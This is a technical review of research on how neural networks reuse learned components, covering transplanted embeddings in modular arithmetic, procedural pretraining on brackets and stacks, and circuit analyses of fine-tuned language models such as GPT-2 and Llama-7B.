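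Training on several operations together sometimes worked where transplants did not. A network trained only on a² + ab + b² needed 80% of the pairs, but it generalised better when it also trained on a² + b² and (a + b)². The harder expression is the average of these two easier ones, so their answers determine it. But mixing operations does not always help. A network that learned addition, subtraction and multiplication together needed more than 30% of the pairs, although 30% was enough for each operation alone.

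### Which parts two operations can share

Park, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation*, offer an explanation of which transplants should work. They write an operation on two numbers as

x₁ ∘ x₂ = ψ(λ₁·φ(x₁) + λ₂·φ(x₂)),

where φ corresponds to the embedding, ψ to the output stage, and the weighted sum between them to the body. Addition uses λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, while subtraction uses 1 and −1 with the same φ. Addition and subtraction can therefore share an embedding but not a body.

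Multiplication and addition can use the same network body because multiplying powers of the same number means adding their exponents. The first six powers of 3 mod 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 has exponent 2 and 4 has exponent 4. Adding these exponents gives 6, and the sixth power is 1, which matches 2 × 4 = 8 = 1 mod 7. A network can therefore multiply by adding angles if its embedding arranges the numbers around a circle in order of their exponents. That order doesn't work for addition, so the two operations can't share an embedding.

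Park and colleagues plotted their networks' embeddings in two dimensions and found circles for both addition and multiplication. The exponent order would also explain why Furuta and colleagues found that multiplication uses all frequencies equally. A circle in exponent order spreads evenly over all frequencies when they are measured in ordinary counting order.

Park and colleagues tested the theory by freezing bodies trained on one operation and training new embeddings and output stages for another. They trained on 5,000 of the 9,409 pairs and counted a network as having grokked if its test accuracy passed 99% within 100,000 steps.

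| Target mod 97 | Source of the body | Steps from scratch | Steps with the inherited body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Addition | 20,367 | 3,939 |
| Addition | Multiplication | 11,647 | 1,087 |
| Subtraction | Division | 38,879 | 2,115 |
| Division | Subtraction | 35,543 | 4,115 |
| (x₁ + x₂)² | Addition | 28,459 | 2,635 |
| (x₁ + x₂)³ | Addition | Never (77% accuracy) | 479 |

The number of steps varied widely around these averages. For (x₁ + x₂)², the standard deviation with the inherited body was 4,666 steps, larger than the average. Even so, the differences are large and all in the predicted direction.

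One of these results conflicts with those of Furuta and colleagues, who found that the body from addition failed on (a + b)³. The success of subtraction's body on division is also surprising, because their body from subtraction failed even on subtraction, though they did not test division. Differences in design may explain this. Park and colleagues used a multi-layer network as the output stage, which could learn to cube a number after the inherited body had added the inputs, while Furuta and colleagues used a single linear layer. In both cases, only the body can combine information about the two numbers, so a successful network must be using the inherited mechanism. Success is therefore stronger evidence of reuse than the probe result in the Domineering experiment.

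The last two rows meet the strict definition, since the sum determines its square and cube but not the reverse. The inherited body may have helped because it had already learned to add, which is the first step in computing these targets. But multiplication also benefited from a body trained on addition, even though addition is not a richer task than multiplication.

### From two numbers to three or four

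The same theory predicts that an embedding learned on sums of two numbers will also work for longer sums, because the angles keep adding up. Park and colleagues copied the embedding from a network that had learned x₁ + x₂ or x₁ × x₂ into a new one, then trained the other parts on three or four numbers.

| Target mod 97 | Training examples | Steps from scratch | Steps with the inherited embedding |
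|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three | 10,000 | Never (32% accuracy) | 29,491 |
| Sum of three | 100,000 | 22,186 in runs that grokked | 3,039 |
| Product of three | 10,000 | Never (26% accuracy) | 11,867 |
| Product of three | 100,000 | Never (55% accuracy) | 1,087 |
| Sum of four | 100,000 | Never (64% accuracy) | 3,559 |
| Product of four | 100,000 | Never (67% accuracy) | 1,737 |

There are 912,673 possible sums of three numbers, so 10,000 examples cover about 1% of them. The 22,186 steps are misleading on their own, because networks trained from scratch averaged only 75% accuracy in that experiment and some runs evidently never grokked. The transplant probably helps more than comparing the two step counts suggests.

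In another test, Park and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 examples containing only the numbers from 0 to 79. With the inherited embedding, networks learned the product of three numbers in 10,679 steps on average and the sum in 61,034. Without it, accuracy stayed below 30%. The inherited embedding could help because it already places the missing numbers, 80 to 96, on the circle. The result is strong evidence for this explanation only if the test problems included those numbers.

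Adding two numbers is easier than adding three, but it isn't a more informative task. The strict definition of "more informative" doesn't apply, because each source example has two inputs and each target example has three. The source task is useful because it teaches the network an encoding that the target task also needs.

### An embedding from a weaker network

A transplant can help even when the source and target tasks are the same. *Let Me Grok for You* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes GrokTransfer, which trains a small network on the target task until it partly generalises, then copies its embedding into a larger network and trains that network on the same examples. The larger network's embedding starts as the product A·B, where A is the small network's embedding and B is a random matrix that adjusts its size. Training can change both A and B.

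They first showed how much the embedding matters by training a simple network on addition mod 113 with four different embeddings. When each number had its own arbitrary code, or an embedding from a commercial language model, the network memorised the training pairs long before it generalised. With binary digits, it generalised steadily. With cosines and sines, like those that grokked networks develop, it generalised perfectly as soon as it had fitted the training data.

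A second task shows how a weak network can supply a good embedding. Each input is a list of 80,000 numbers. The first two are each 1 or −1, and the label is their product. The rest are noise, each 0.05 or −0.05. The squares of the noise values add up to about 200, compared with 2 for the informative pair. A large network can therefore use the noise to memorise the 400 training examples. It fitted them by the fifth pass through the data but began to generalise only around the 80th.

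A network with three hidden units can't exceed 75% accuracy on this task, because there are four combinations of signs and it needs a unit for each. But when it reached that limit, its three units responded mainly to the two informative numbers, reducing each input from 80,000 numbers to three, with much less noise. Xu and colleagues prove that a large network that inherits these three units can, with high probability, fit the training data and generalise almost perfectly after one training step. The proof assumes that the inherited embedding has the form they observed in experiments, and the result applies only to this artificial task.

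An eight-layer transformer learned modular addition faster when it started with an embedding copied from a small, simple network with 30% test accuracy. Training both networks took 74 seconds in total, while training the transformer from scratch took 393. Copying the embedding also removed most of the delay between memorisation and generalisation. But embeddings taken before the small network had begun to grok left the transformer with poor test accuracy.

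In GrokTransfer, the source task has the same inputs and labels as the target task, so it is no more informative. The experiments show only what an embedding can carry from one network to another. They are also a useful control for studies of more informative source tasks, because a transferred model may learn faster than one trained from scratch without benefiting from the extra information in the source labels.

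### The order of two pretraining tasks

The order in which a network learns its tasks can also change its circuits. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* by training two-layer transformers on two conflicting tasks, without copying parts between networks. The input contains four strings of five symbols, each followed by an answer, and then a fifth string with no answer. The answer is always the string's first symbol in one task and its last in the other. The network has to work out from the four examples which symbol of the fifth string to copy.

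One group of networks trained on both tasks equally throughout. The other group started with 90% copy-last examples, and this share fell steadily to 50%. All 100 networks in the second group generalised to new strings, compared with 22 of the 100 in the first. Starting with mostly copy-first examples worked just as well.

The researchers compared only the networks that had generalised, so failure to generalise does not explain the internal differences below. They replaced the second layer's attention output with its average value and measured accuracy again.

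| Training | Copy-first after ablation | Copy-last after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly copy-last at first | 2.1% | 99.1% |
| Equal mixture | 51.9% | 42.9% |

In networks that initially learned mostly copy-last, only copy-first depended on this attention. In the others, both tasks did. Activation patching gave a similar result. The researchers changed the answers in the four examples to indicate the other task, then restored single activations from the original run. After equal training, restoring one input to the second layer's attention recovered both tasks. After unequal training, copy-first depended mainly on that attention and copy-last mainly on the feedforward network, with some overlap.

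As a simple model of safety training, the researchers fine-tuned the networks to output a refusal symbol on one of the two tasks and keep answering the other. Networks with a shared circuit also began to refuse the other task, much more than networks with separate circuits did, especially early in fine-tuning. Patching showed that refusal relied on the components that had mattered most before fine-tuning, so the networks had adapted existing circuits to the new task.

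Neither copying task is more informative than the other, so a richer source task did not cause these differences in circuits. Task order alone may not explain them either. A share that falls steadily from 90% to 50% averages 70%, so the two groups also differed in how much they practised each task.

In a second experiment, Bruijns and colleagues trained networks to write short descriptions of people that were supposed to follow rules, such as that anyone named Bob is a builder. Some of the pretraining sentences broke the rules. Their share rose from 5% to 80% during pretraining for one group of networks and stayed at 40% for the other, so both groups saw about the same total number of them. All the networks then trained only on sentences that followed the rules.

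After this fine-tuning, both groups almost never broke the rules when they wrote freely. But on prompts designed to trigger a particular rule, the group that had started with mostly correct sentences gave less probability to answers that broke it. In that group, the first layer's attention to the word that triggers the rule (here "Bob") was stronger, and removing it did more damage. The two groups had therefore learned to apply the rules differently. Both experiments used small networks and artificial data, and it is unclear whether training order has the same effect in large language models, which learn many overlapping tasks at once.

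## Language models first trained on formal languages and algorithms

Several groups have trained language models on artificial sequences before ordinary text. This tests the effect of training order in networks closer to practical size. They call the first stage procedural pretraining or pre-pretraining. Its data are more informative than ordinary text only in the loose sense, because they have more explicit structure but don't contain the answers to the later task.

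One kind of data consists of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). A model can't predict which bracket will open next, but a closing bracket must match the most recent one that is still open. In a stack task, each number goes on top of a pile, P removes the top item, and the model lists what is left from the top down, so the answer to "1 2 3 P" is "2 1". Both tasks require the model to find the right earlier symbol, and English often does too. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", not the nearer "cabinet".

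### How much ordinary text a first stage can replace

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, on about 665 million tokens of web text. They first trained some copies briefly on artificial strings or on other web text. For each artificial language with rules, the table shows the result from the best first-stage length they tried.

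| First stage | Example | Final loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.780 |
| Random whole numbers | 7 2 9 4 | 3.798 |
| Copied strings | 123123 | 3.792 |
| One type of bracket | ((())) | 3.760 |
| Other web text | – | 3.754 |
| Nested brackets, 64 types | ([{}]) | 3.743 |
| Overlapping brackets, 64 types | ([{])} | 3.741 |

A first stage of training on random numbers or copied strings made the models slightly worse, so an extra stage doesn't help by itself. But a first stage of ordinary web text gave two-thirds of the largest improvement. The remaining difference of 0.013 between web text and overlapping brackets is no larger than the uncertainty Hu and colleagues report for each figure.

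Another of their tests shows a clearer difference between the two. The model reads a passage in which a list of words appears twice, and the test measures how well it predicts the second copy. The loss was 3.393 without a first stage, 3.354 after web text and 3.297 after overlapping brackets, with uncertainties of at most 0.012. One would expect the brackets to help here, because they also require the model to look back for an earlier item.

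Hu and colleagues predicted that the best artificial language would contain hierarchical dependencies and have rules that a transformer can learn well enough to handle longer strings. Overlapping brackets meet both conditions, because a model can check them by keeping a separate count for each type. With several types of nested bracket, it also has to remember the order in which they opened. Models trained first on either language ended with almost the same loss, but those trained on overlapping brackets needed only half as many training steps to reach it. The results therefore support the learnability condition mainly for training speed.

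The rule that every bracket must close also mattered. Hu and colleagues generated strings that had the same frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples as the original strings but did not follow this rule. All of these helped less than the originals. After a certain amount of bracket training, however, the loss on web text rose again. In a larger test, a model with a billion weights reached the same loss with 33% fewer tokens in total when it was trained on brackets first.

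*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to code and mathematics. Its most useful source tasks were sorting a list, removing duplicates from a list, and merging two lists without duplicates. The table shows how much of the ordinary data a model needed after pretraining on such tasks to match a model trained on all of it.

| Target data | Smaller models (about 124 million weights) | Larger models (1.3 billion weights) |
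|---|---|---|
| Web text | 55% | 66% |
| Code with comments | 67% | 75% |
| School-style mathematics problems | 86% | – |

The smaller models needed 2.1 million artificial tokens, compared with 655 million ordinary tokens for web text and about a billion for code. The savings were smaller for the larger models, which also trained on about ten times as much data, but their perplexity on web text (roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among) still fell from 28.8 to 27.3.

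### Do the bracket heads still matter for English?

Hu and colleagues tested whether a model uses anything it learned from brackets, since a lower loss doesn't show that it does. They trained a model on overlapping brackets and searched for the half of its attention heads that mattered most for predicting the brackets. After training the whole model on web text, they ablated the heads outside that half.

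With only the chosen half of its heads active, the model predicted web text and judged grammar better than with random halves or the half left out. It still did worse than the full network, so other heads had also become useful. Those heads seem to matter most for word forms, such as irregular plurals, where disabling them did more damage than on sentence structure.

This is stronger evidence of reuse than a probe could provide, and it fits Lin's finding that a fine-tuned GPT-2 relied on its pretrained representations. However, the random halves matched the chosen half only in total number of heads, and some layers may matter more than others for any task. If the chosen half happened to include more heads from those layers, it would have outperformed the random halves even without reuse. Random halves with the same number of heads in each layer would be a stricter comparison.

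Reuse doesn't always help. The bracket stage raised average accuracy on the grammar test only from 71.0% to 71.8%, and accuracy fell on some subtests.

### Moving attention or feed-forward layers alone

Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, looked for the parts of a network responsible for the benefit of pretraining. Most of their transformers had only two layers with four attention heads each. The pretraining tasks included brackets, stacks, copying, removing duplicates and predicting a cellular automaton. The fine-tuning tasks included retrieval, addition, multiplication, sorting and predicting a word in simple children's stories.

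The researchers transplanted the attention layers, the feed-forward layers or the whole network, then trained all the weights on the target task. Most of the transplants in modular arithmetic, by contrast, used frozen parts.

The clearest results are for retrieval. The network receives 30 pairs of symbols, then the first symbol of one of those pairs, and must output the second. Networks trained from scratch answered correctly 11% of the time.

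| Source task | Whole network | Attention layers only | Feed-forward layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the input | 19% | 99% | 7% |
| Stack | 55% | 99% | 7% |
| Removing duplicates | 19% | 89% | 8% |
| Nested brackets, four types | 98% | 12% | 9% |

Copying attention layers alone often worked much better than copying the whole network. Shinnick and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward layers had learned something specific to the source task that interfered with the target task. A difference in embeddings could also explain the result. When they copied the whole network but the source and target tasks used different symbols, they gave every symbol the same initial embedding, the average of the source task's embeddings. The attention-only transplant used random embeddings, which distinguish the symbols from the start.

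In these small networks, the benefit of pretraining often came from the attention layers, but pretraining on brackets was a large exception. Transferring only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers removed its benefit for retrieval, so that benefit must depend on a combination of parts, possibly including the position embeddings. Feed-forward layers alone never clearly beat a random start on retrieval, addition or sorting.

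The researchers also combined attention layers from a network trained to remove duplicates with feed-forward layers from one trained on the cellular automaton. The hybrid reached 94% on retrieval, 80% on addition, 99% on sorting and 83% on addition with the digits reversed. The attention layers alone had reached 54% on reversed addition. But networks trained from scratch averaged 76% on that task, with a standard deviation of 23 points, so the improvement from 54% to 83% is weak evidence of what the feed-forward layers contributed.

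Jiang and colleagues found that in larger models, the best layers to copy depended on the target data. Copying only the attention layers worked best for pure code, only the feed-forward layers for natural language, and both for text that mixed language with code or mathematics. On natural language, a model with only the feed-forward layers copied needed 42% as much web text to match an ordinary model, compared with 55% when the whole network was copied. Jiang and colleagues do not explain this result, which is odd because many researchers think feed-forward layers store facts, and sorted lists of arbitrary symbols contain no facts about the world.

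### A few sharp heads

To see how widely each head spreads its attention, Jiang and colleagues measure the entropy of its attention weights,

H = −Σ p_i log p_i,

where p_i is the share of attention on token i. With natural logarithms, a head that attends to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its attention equally among 20 tokens has an entropy of 3.0. Low entropy therefore means sharp attention.

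In a network trained on stacks and then on retrieval, five of the eight heads had an entropy of about 0.8, equivalent to attending equally to about two tokens. The other three had an entropy near 3.0. Jiang and colleagues then repeated the retrieval training, starting with only three heads copied from the stack-trained network. Copying the three lowest-entropy heads worked at least as well as copying all the attention layers, while copying the three highest-entropy heads worked about as well as a random start.

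So a few heads can provide the whole benefit. But the researchers identified those heads only after fine-tuning, when they could see which ones had become sharp on the target task. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could have picked them out beforehand, or that they were already sharp when they were copied.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether sharp attention alone is enough. They trained a network on retrieval from scratch, with a penalty that pushed three of its heads towards an entropy of 0.8. It did much worse than the network with stack-trained heads. The penalty contains no information about which tokens are the right ones, and attending sharply to the wrong ones is of little use. Jiang and colleagues therefore regard low entropy as a side effect of what the heads learned.

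### What remains after longer training on ordinary text

Training a language model takes much longer than fine-tuning on retrieval, so it could erase the effects of the first stage. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained models with 135 million and 360 million weights on stacks, then on 2.7 and 7.2 billion tokens of educational web text, respectively. The stack stage added only about 1% more tokens. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on multi-step questions, such as where the director of a given film was born.

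The smaller model improved on all three sets of questions. Its scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answers on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 38.1 to 42.0 on MuSiQue, from 41.3 to 43.5 on HotpotQA and from 50.4 to 51.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The larger model improved on the first two and stayed about the same on the third, though this result comes from a single pretraining run. The researchers also fine-tuned copies of the smaller model saved at earlier points in its training on web text. The copies with a stack stage scored higher than those without one every time.

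However, the stack stage did not make the models better at predicting web text. The smaller model's loss was about the same with or without it, and the larger model's was slightly higher with it. This loss alone would not have revealed the first stage's effect.

The improvement was also narrow. It appeared on questions where each step needs the answer to the previous one, but not consistently on questions that compare or combine separate facts. When Shinnick and colleagues replaced the stack with a queue, where P removes the oldest item instead of the newest, the models did worse on the questions than models with no first stage, though their loss on web text was similar. It isn't obvious why learning to remove the newest item should help a model follow a chain of facts when learning to remove the oldest hurts, and the paper doesn't trace the circuits that might explain it.

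The stack stage helped most at the beginning of training on web text, less in the middle, and not at all at the end. When it came at the end, the highest learning rate tested cut the MuSiQue score to 23.6, presumably because it damaged what the model had learned from text. The lowest left the score at 37.9, about what it would have been without the stage. The effect of the same examples therefore depends on what the model has already learned, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the stack stage simply adds a skill.

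In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million weights on about 100 billion tokens of the same kind of web text. That is about 400 tokens per weight, compared with 20 in the stack experiments. They compared brackets and simple algorithms with a new source task, formal logic. In this task, the model is given premises, the steps derived so far and a goal, and has to write the next step. For example, it can derive "Q" from "P implies Q" and "P".

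| First stage | Final perplexity | Average accuracy on 17 skill tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% |
| Simple algorithms | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| Brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% |
| Logic | 11.074 | 87.4% |

A clear gap in perplexity opened within the first billion tokens, but by the end it was at most 1%. On the grammar test that Hu and colleagues had used, all four models levelled off at around 80%. They still differed on the skill tasks, which include string manipulation, word formation and reading comprehension. By the end, training first on logic gave a score ten points higher than ordinary training, while training first on simple algorithms gave a slightly lower score than ordinary training.

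The choice of tasks may exaggerate that lead. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of the models first trained on symbolic data reached 80% accuracy, so they would have excluded any task that only the ordinary model learned. This selection is a less likely explanation for the seven-point gap between logic and brackets, because a task was kept if either of those models reached 80%.

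They also compared the models' activations after all 100 billion tokens. In the middle layers, the logic model resembled the ordinary one less than the bracket and algorithm models did, and its activations varied along fewer directions. It also tolerated the removal of weights better, and with about a third of them removed it was still as accurate as the intact ordinary model. A first stage can evidently change a network's internals in ways that long training doesn't undo, though these comparisons don't identify a circuit that persisted.

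### Are the starting weights simply a better size?

How well a transformer learns depends on the size of its starting weights, and training on any data changes that size. Pretraining on brackets or stacks might therefore help only by leaving weights that are easier to learn from, regardless of the structure in the data. Lippl and Lindsey's theory makes this more plausible, because in the networks they study, the size of the pretrained weights affects which features fine-tuning reuses.

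Shinnick and colleagues (2025) ran two tests of whether only the size of the pretrained weights matters. First, they shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps every value but destroys the arrangement. If only size mattered, the shuffled weights would work just as well. Second, they added random noise to each weight. A little noise barely changes the overall size of the weights, so a sharp drop in accuracy would mean that their precise values matter. Large amounts of noise are harder to interpret because they also make the weights bigger. The table shows the accuracy on each target task with its best source task.

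| Target task | Pretrained weights | Shuffled | Moderate noise (0.05) | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 98.9% | 17.2% | 50.8% | 11.3% |
| Addition | 87.8% | 61.0% | 62.1% | 59.1% |
| Reversed addition | 90.1% | 82.9% | 91.0% | 76.4% |
| Sorting | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.9% | 82.7% |
| Word in a children's story | 41.6% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 40.2% |

For retrieval and addition, shuffling the weights removed nearly all of the benefit, so their size can't explain it. For sorting, about 70% of the benefit remained. Results for reversed addition varied too much between runs to show whether the size of the weights explains the benefit.

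Jiang and colleagues also ran a control in which they shuffled the symbols within each artificial sequence before training, which keeps the symbols' frequencies but removes the rule. On retrieval, addition and sorting, networks trained on the shuffled sequences did no better than ones trained from scratch. This rules out extra training steps and familiarity with the symbols as explanations for the gains on those tasks.

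The 2026 stack study includes a similar test on a harder problem, where the network has to follow up to four links in a chain. Shinnick and colleagues either shuffled the stack-trained weights or replaced them with random ones of the same average and spread. Both versions learned somewhat better than an ordinary random start, but only the intact weights led to near-perfect accuracy. The arrangement of the weights therefore contributes more than their size on this problem.

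The evidence that networks reuse what they learned in pretraining is weakest for language. In the children's stories, the benefit was only 1.4 points, and about two-thirds of it survived shuffling the weights. That network was tiny and predicted a single word from a vocabulary of 2,000, so the proportion may be quite different in a model with a billion weights. Hu and colleagues' experiment with disabled heads is evidence that larger models do reuse what they learned from brackets, but it doesn't measure how much of the reduction in web text needed comes from that reuse. Shuffling a larger model's weights after training on brackets and before training on web text would measure this directly.

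## Large language models fine-tuned on one narrow task

Models trained first on brackets or stacks still have to learn language. In most practical fine-tuning, the model has already learned it from its source task, predicting ordinary text, and its target task is narrow, such as judging film reviews or doing arithmetic.

Text prediction is more informative than a narrow task only in the loose sense. The next word of a film review, for example, rarely determines whether the review is favourable. Some narrow tasks are also sentences to complete, such as "Box M contains the", and there the next word is the answer to both tasks, so neither is more informative. Text prediction seems more informative overall because it covers many different questions and because models learn more from it than how to fill individual gaps. Tzach and colleagues found that their small BERT model learned larger structures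 of language, which its training did not score directly.

Fine-tuning might reuse the mechanisms a model learned from text, mask them with a small change, or build new ones. The theory of simple networks suggests that reuse is more likely, since Lippl and Lindsey's formula penalises new features more than old ones, but this theory doesn't apply directly to transformers.

### GPT-2 and a decision task from neuroscience

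Lin's comparison of GPT-2 with and without pretraining used a task that neuroscientists give to animals. The animal watches dots that vary in motion and colour, and a cue tells it which of the two to judge. Lin turned each trial into text. A number c, drawn at random between −B and B, sets the strength of the motion evidence:

left = (1 − c)/2 and right = (1 + c)/2.

The same formulas, with a separate c, give the amounts of green and red. If c is 0.4 for motion and −0.2 for colour, the text lists left 0.3, right 0.7, green 0.6 and red 0.4. The correct response is "Choose right" if the cue is motion and "Choose left" if it is colour, because green stands for left. The model therefore has to read the cue, find the relevant pair of numbers and compare them.

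A GPT-2 model trained from scratch needed ten times as many examples as the pretrained one to perform equally well. GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and Lin disabled one head at a time and measured accuracy again. In the fine-tuned model, accuracy depended mostly on heads in later layers, and the same heads mattered when Lin changed the fine-tuning settings. In the model trained from scratch, accuracy fell sharply only when Lin disabled heads in the first layer, which attended to the numbers in the prompt.

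The important heads in the fine-tuned model showed no attention pattern specific to the task, and the corresponding heads in the other model had not developed the same pattern. Lin suggests that these heads do general language work learned in pretraining.

Ablation only partly shows what the heads in either model do. GPT-2 can answer "left", "right" or something invalid, so disabling a late head might lower accuracy by disrupting the wording of the answer rather than the comparison of numbers. In the model trained from scratch, a classifier could predict the response better from heads in later layers than from those in the first, even though disabling any one later head did little. Several later heads may do the same job, so removing them one at a time might not reveal their role. Lin guesses that the first layer picks out the numbers and later layers make the decision, but the study doesn't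 confirm this. Lin also acknowledges that the study covers only one task and that much of the evidence is qualitative.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, training first on the odd-or-even task consistently changed the mechanism even in Pythia models that had already been pretrained.

Most other studies of fine-tuned language models don't include a comparison model trained from scratch. They compare a model before and after fine-tuning, which shows what fine-tuning changed but not what training on the target task alone would have produced.

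### A small change on top of an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied networks whose original abilities they knew because they had built those abilities in. They made some with Tracr, which converts a short program directly into transformer weights. They trained others on strings from an artificial grammar, each preceded by markers that specified a task, such as counting, and a letter to count.

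The grammar-trained networks first learned to count the letters a, b and c, and were then fine-tuned only to count b. Some of the fine-tuning strings had one more b than a, so a network could answer by counting the a's and adding one. This shortcut correctly gives 5 for a string with four a's and five b's, but it also gives 5 for a string with four a's and seven b's, where the correct answer is 7.

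Whether a network learned the shortcut depended on its pretraining. If only 0.1% of the counting questions in pretraining were about b, the fine-tuned network usually did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. If questions about b were more common, the network learned to count b properly, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings didn't follow the pattern.

Jain and colleagues call the "add one" step a wrapper, meaning a small change on top of an ability that remains largely intact. They searched the fine-tuned networks for the neurons whose removal most improved the counting of a's. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old ability and damaged the new one. A linear probe could still recover the number of a's from the hidden states. In the Tracr networks, where attention patterns are easy to interpret, attention stayed on the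 a's after fine-tuning on b, and shifted only when the learning rate was higher and the shortcut was absent.

The researchers then trained the fine-tuned networks to count *a* again. Those that had often counted *b* in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had learned the shortcut took about 3,000. A control network pretrained to count *b* instead of *a* needed about 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher learning rate.

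The difference between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is modest. The design also made a wrapper likely, because the new answer was often the old answer plus one. The result applies only to fine-tuning at learning rates 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining.

Jain and colleagues also tested models that write simple English stories. They pretrained the models to include features such as a plot twist on request, then fine-tuned them not to write twists. The most effective of three fine-tuning methods reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a model that had never trained on twists. Both models then trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the other model's. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%, and after 3,000 they were 75% and 81%. The fine-tuned model's early lead shows that the ability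 had survived in some form. Narrow fine-tuning can still leave detectable traces in a model's activations, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows.

### The same circuit, working better

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking in Llama-7B, a seven-billion-weight language model that was full-sized for its time. Entity tracking here means keeping track of which object is in which box. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The key is in Box M, the map is in Box R", and ends with an unfinished sentence about one of them, such as "Box M contains the".

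The researchers compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations, and Goat and FLoat on arithmetic. Fine-tuning changed all of FLoat's weights, whereas Goat used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

To find the circuit in Llama-7B, they replaced what one attention head passes to another with activations from a prompt about different boxes and objects, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. This led them to 72 heads in four groups:

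1. Heads at the first mention of the box's label collect information about that part of the list.
2. Heads at the second mention of the label work out the object's position in the list.
3. Heads at the end of the prompt receive this position and pass it on.
4. Other heads at the end of the prompt use the position to find the object and copy it into the answer.

Activation patching supports this account. When the researchers inserted activations from a prompt that asked about the third box, the model tended to name the third object listed in its own prompt. The middle two groups therefore carry a position rather than the name of a box or object.

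The researchers then took the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced the output of every other head with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat | Arithmetic (LoRA) | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat | Arithmetic (all weights) | 82% | 72% |

Guessing among the boxes gives 14% accuracy, and random sets of heads of the same size scored about zero. In Goat and FLoat, the original circuit was more accurate than the whole of Llama-7B, so fine-tuning had improved it, but it didn't account for the fine-tuned models' full 82% accuracy. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat separately, they found 175 heads in each, including most of the original 72. The additional heads had the same four functions.

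They also copied activations from Goat and FLoat into Llama-7B while it processed the same prompt. Copying only the outputs of the fourth group raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Llama-7B could use these activations, which suggests that fine-tuning had preserved the way the model encodes the information. However, the fourth group's outputs depend on every earlier step, so the improvement may arise before that group. Copying the outputs of the third group also helped considerably, so at least part of the improvement comes from earlier in the circuit.

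The experiment tested only attention heads, since the feed-forward layers stayed active throughout. More importantly, none of the three models had been fine-tuned specifically to keep track of boxes. There is no obvious reason why training on arithmetic would replace a model's method of tracking boxes, so it is less surprising that the method survived. Prakash and colleagues caution that they examined only one task and that others might give different results.

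### Arithmetic that models start out doing badly

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that earlier studies mostly used tasks the original model could already do. They instead fine-tuned models directly on arithmetic tasks with low starting accuracy. The table gives accuracy before and after training all the weights.

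| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 46.9% | 96.8% |
| Addition and subtraction up to 500 | 9.9% | 63.6% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 95.8% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 91.5% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.4% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0% | 100% |

Their circuits consist of nodes, such as attention heads and feed-forward layers, and edges, the connections between them. A gradient-based estimate gives each edge a score for how much the output would change if that edge carried activations from an altered prompt, for example one with a minus sign in place of a plus. The researchers kept the 5% of edges with the highest scores, repeated this at a series of checkpoints during fine-tuning, and calculated a rate of change:

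Δ = (1/n) · Σ (changes between one checkpoint and the next) / (number in the starting circuit),

where n is the number of steps from one checkpoint to the next and the changes are either nodes or edges that enter or leave the circuit.

Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Most of the new nodes were in middle and later layers, and most of the changed edges were in middle layers. The early layers stayed much the same. The pattern held for models with 1.4, 2.7 and 6.7 billion weights, and the largest had the highest rates of change. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing components, forming new circuits.

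Edges change more than nodes partly because of how each is counted. A node stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does. If a head has 20 edges in the circuit and fine-tuning replaces 10 of them, 10 edges have left and 10 have entered, but the number of nodes hasn't changed. Edges with scores close to the 5% cutoff can also enter or leave after a tiny change in score. The rates therefore show that connections changed, but exaggerate how much more they changed than the components did.

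The starting circuit could reproduce at least 77% of the original model's behaviour on the main tasks, but most of that behaviour was wrong. Comparing it with the final circuit therefore does not compare two working methods of addition.

A further experiment suggests that the changed edges matter. Wang and colleagues identified the five layers where edges had changed most, then fine-tuned the original model again with LoRA, giving those layers more trainable weights than the others. On number sequences, accuracy reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they gave the extra weights to five random layers. On multiplication and division, accuracy was 96.0% with the most-changed layers and 95.5% with random ones.

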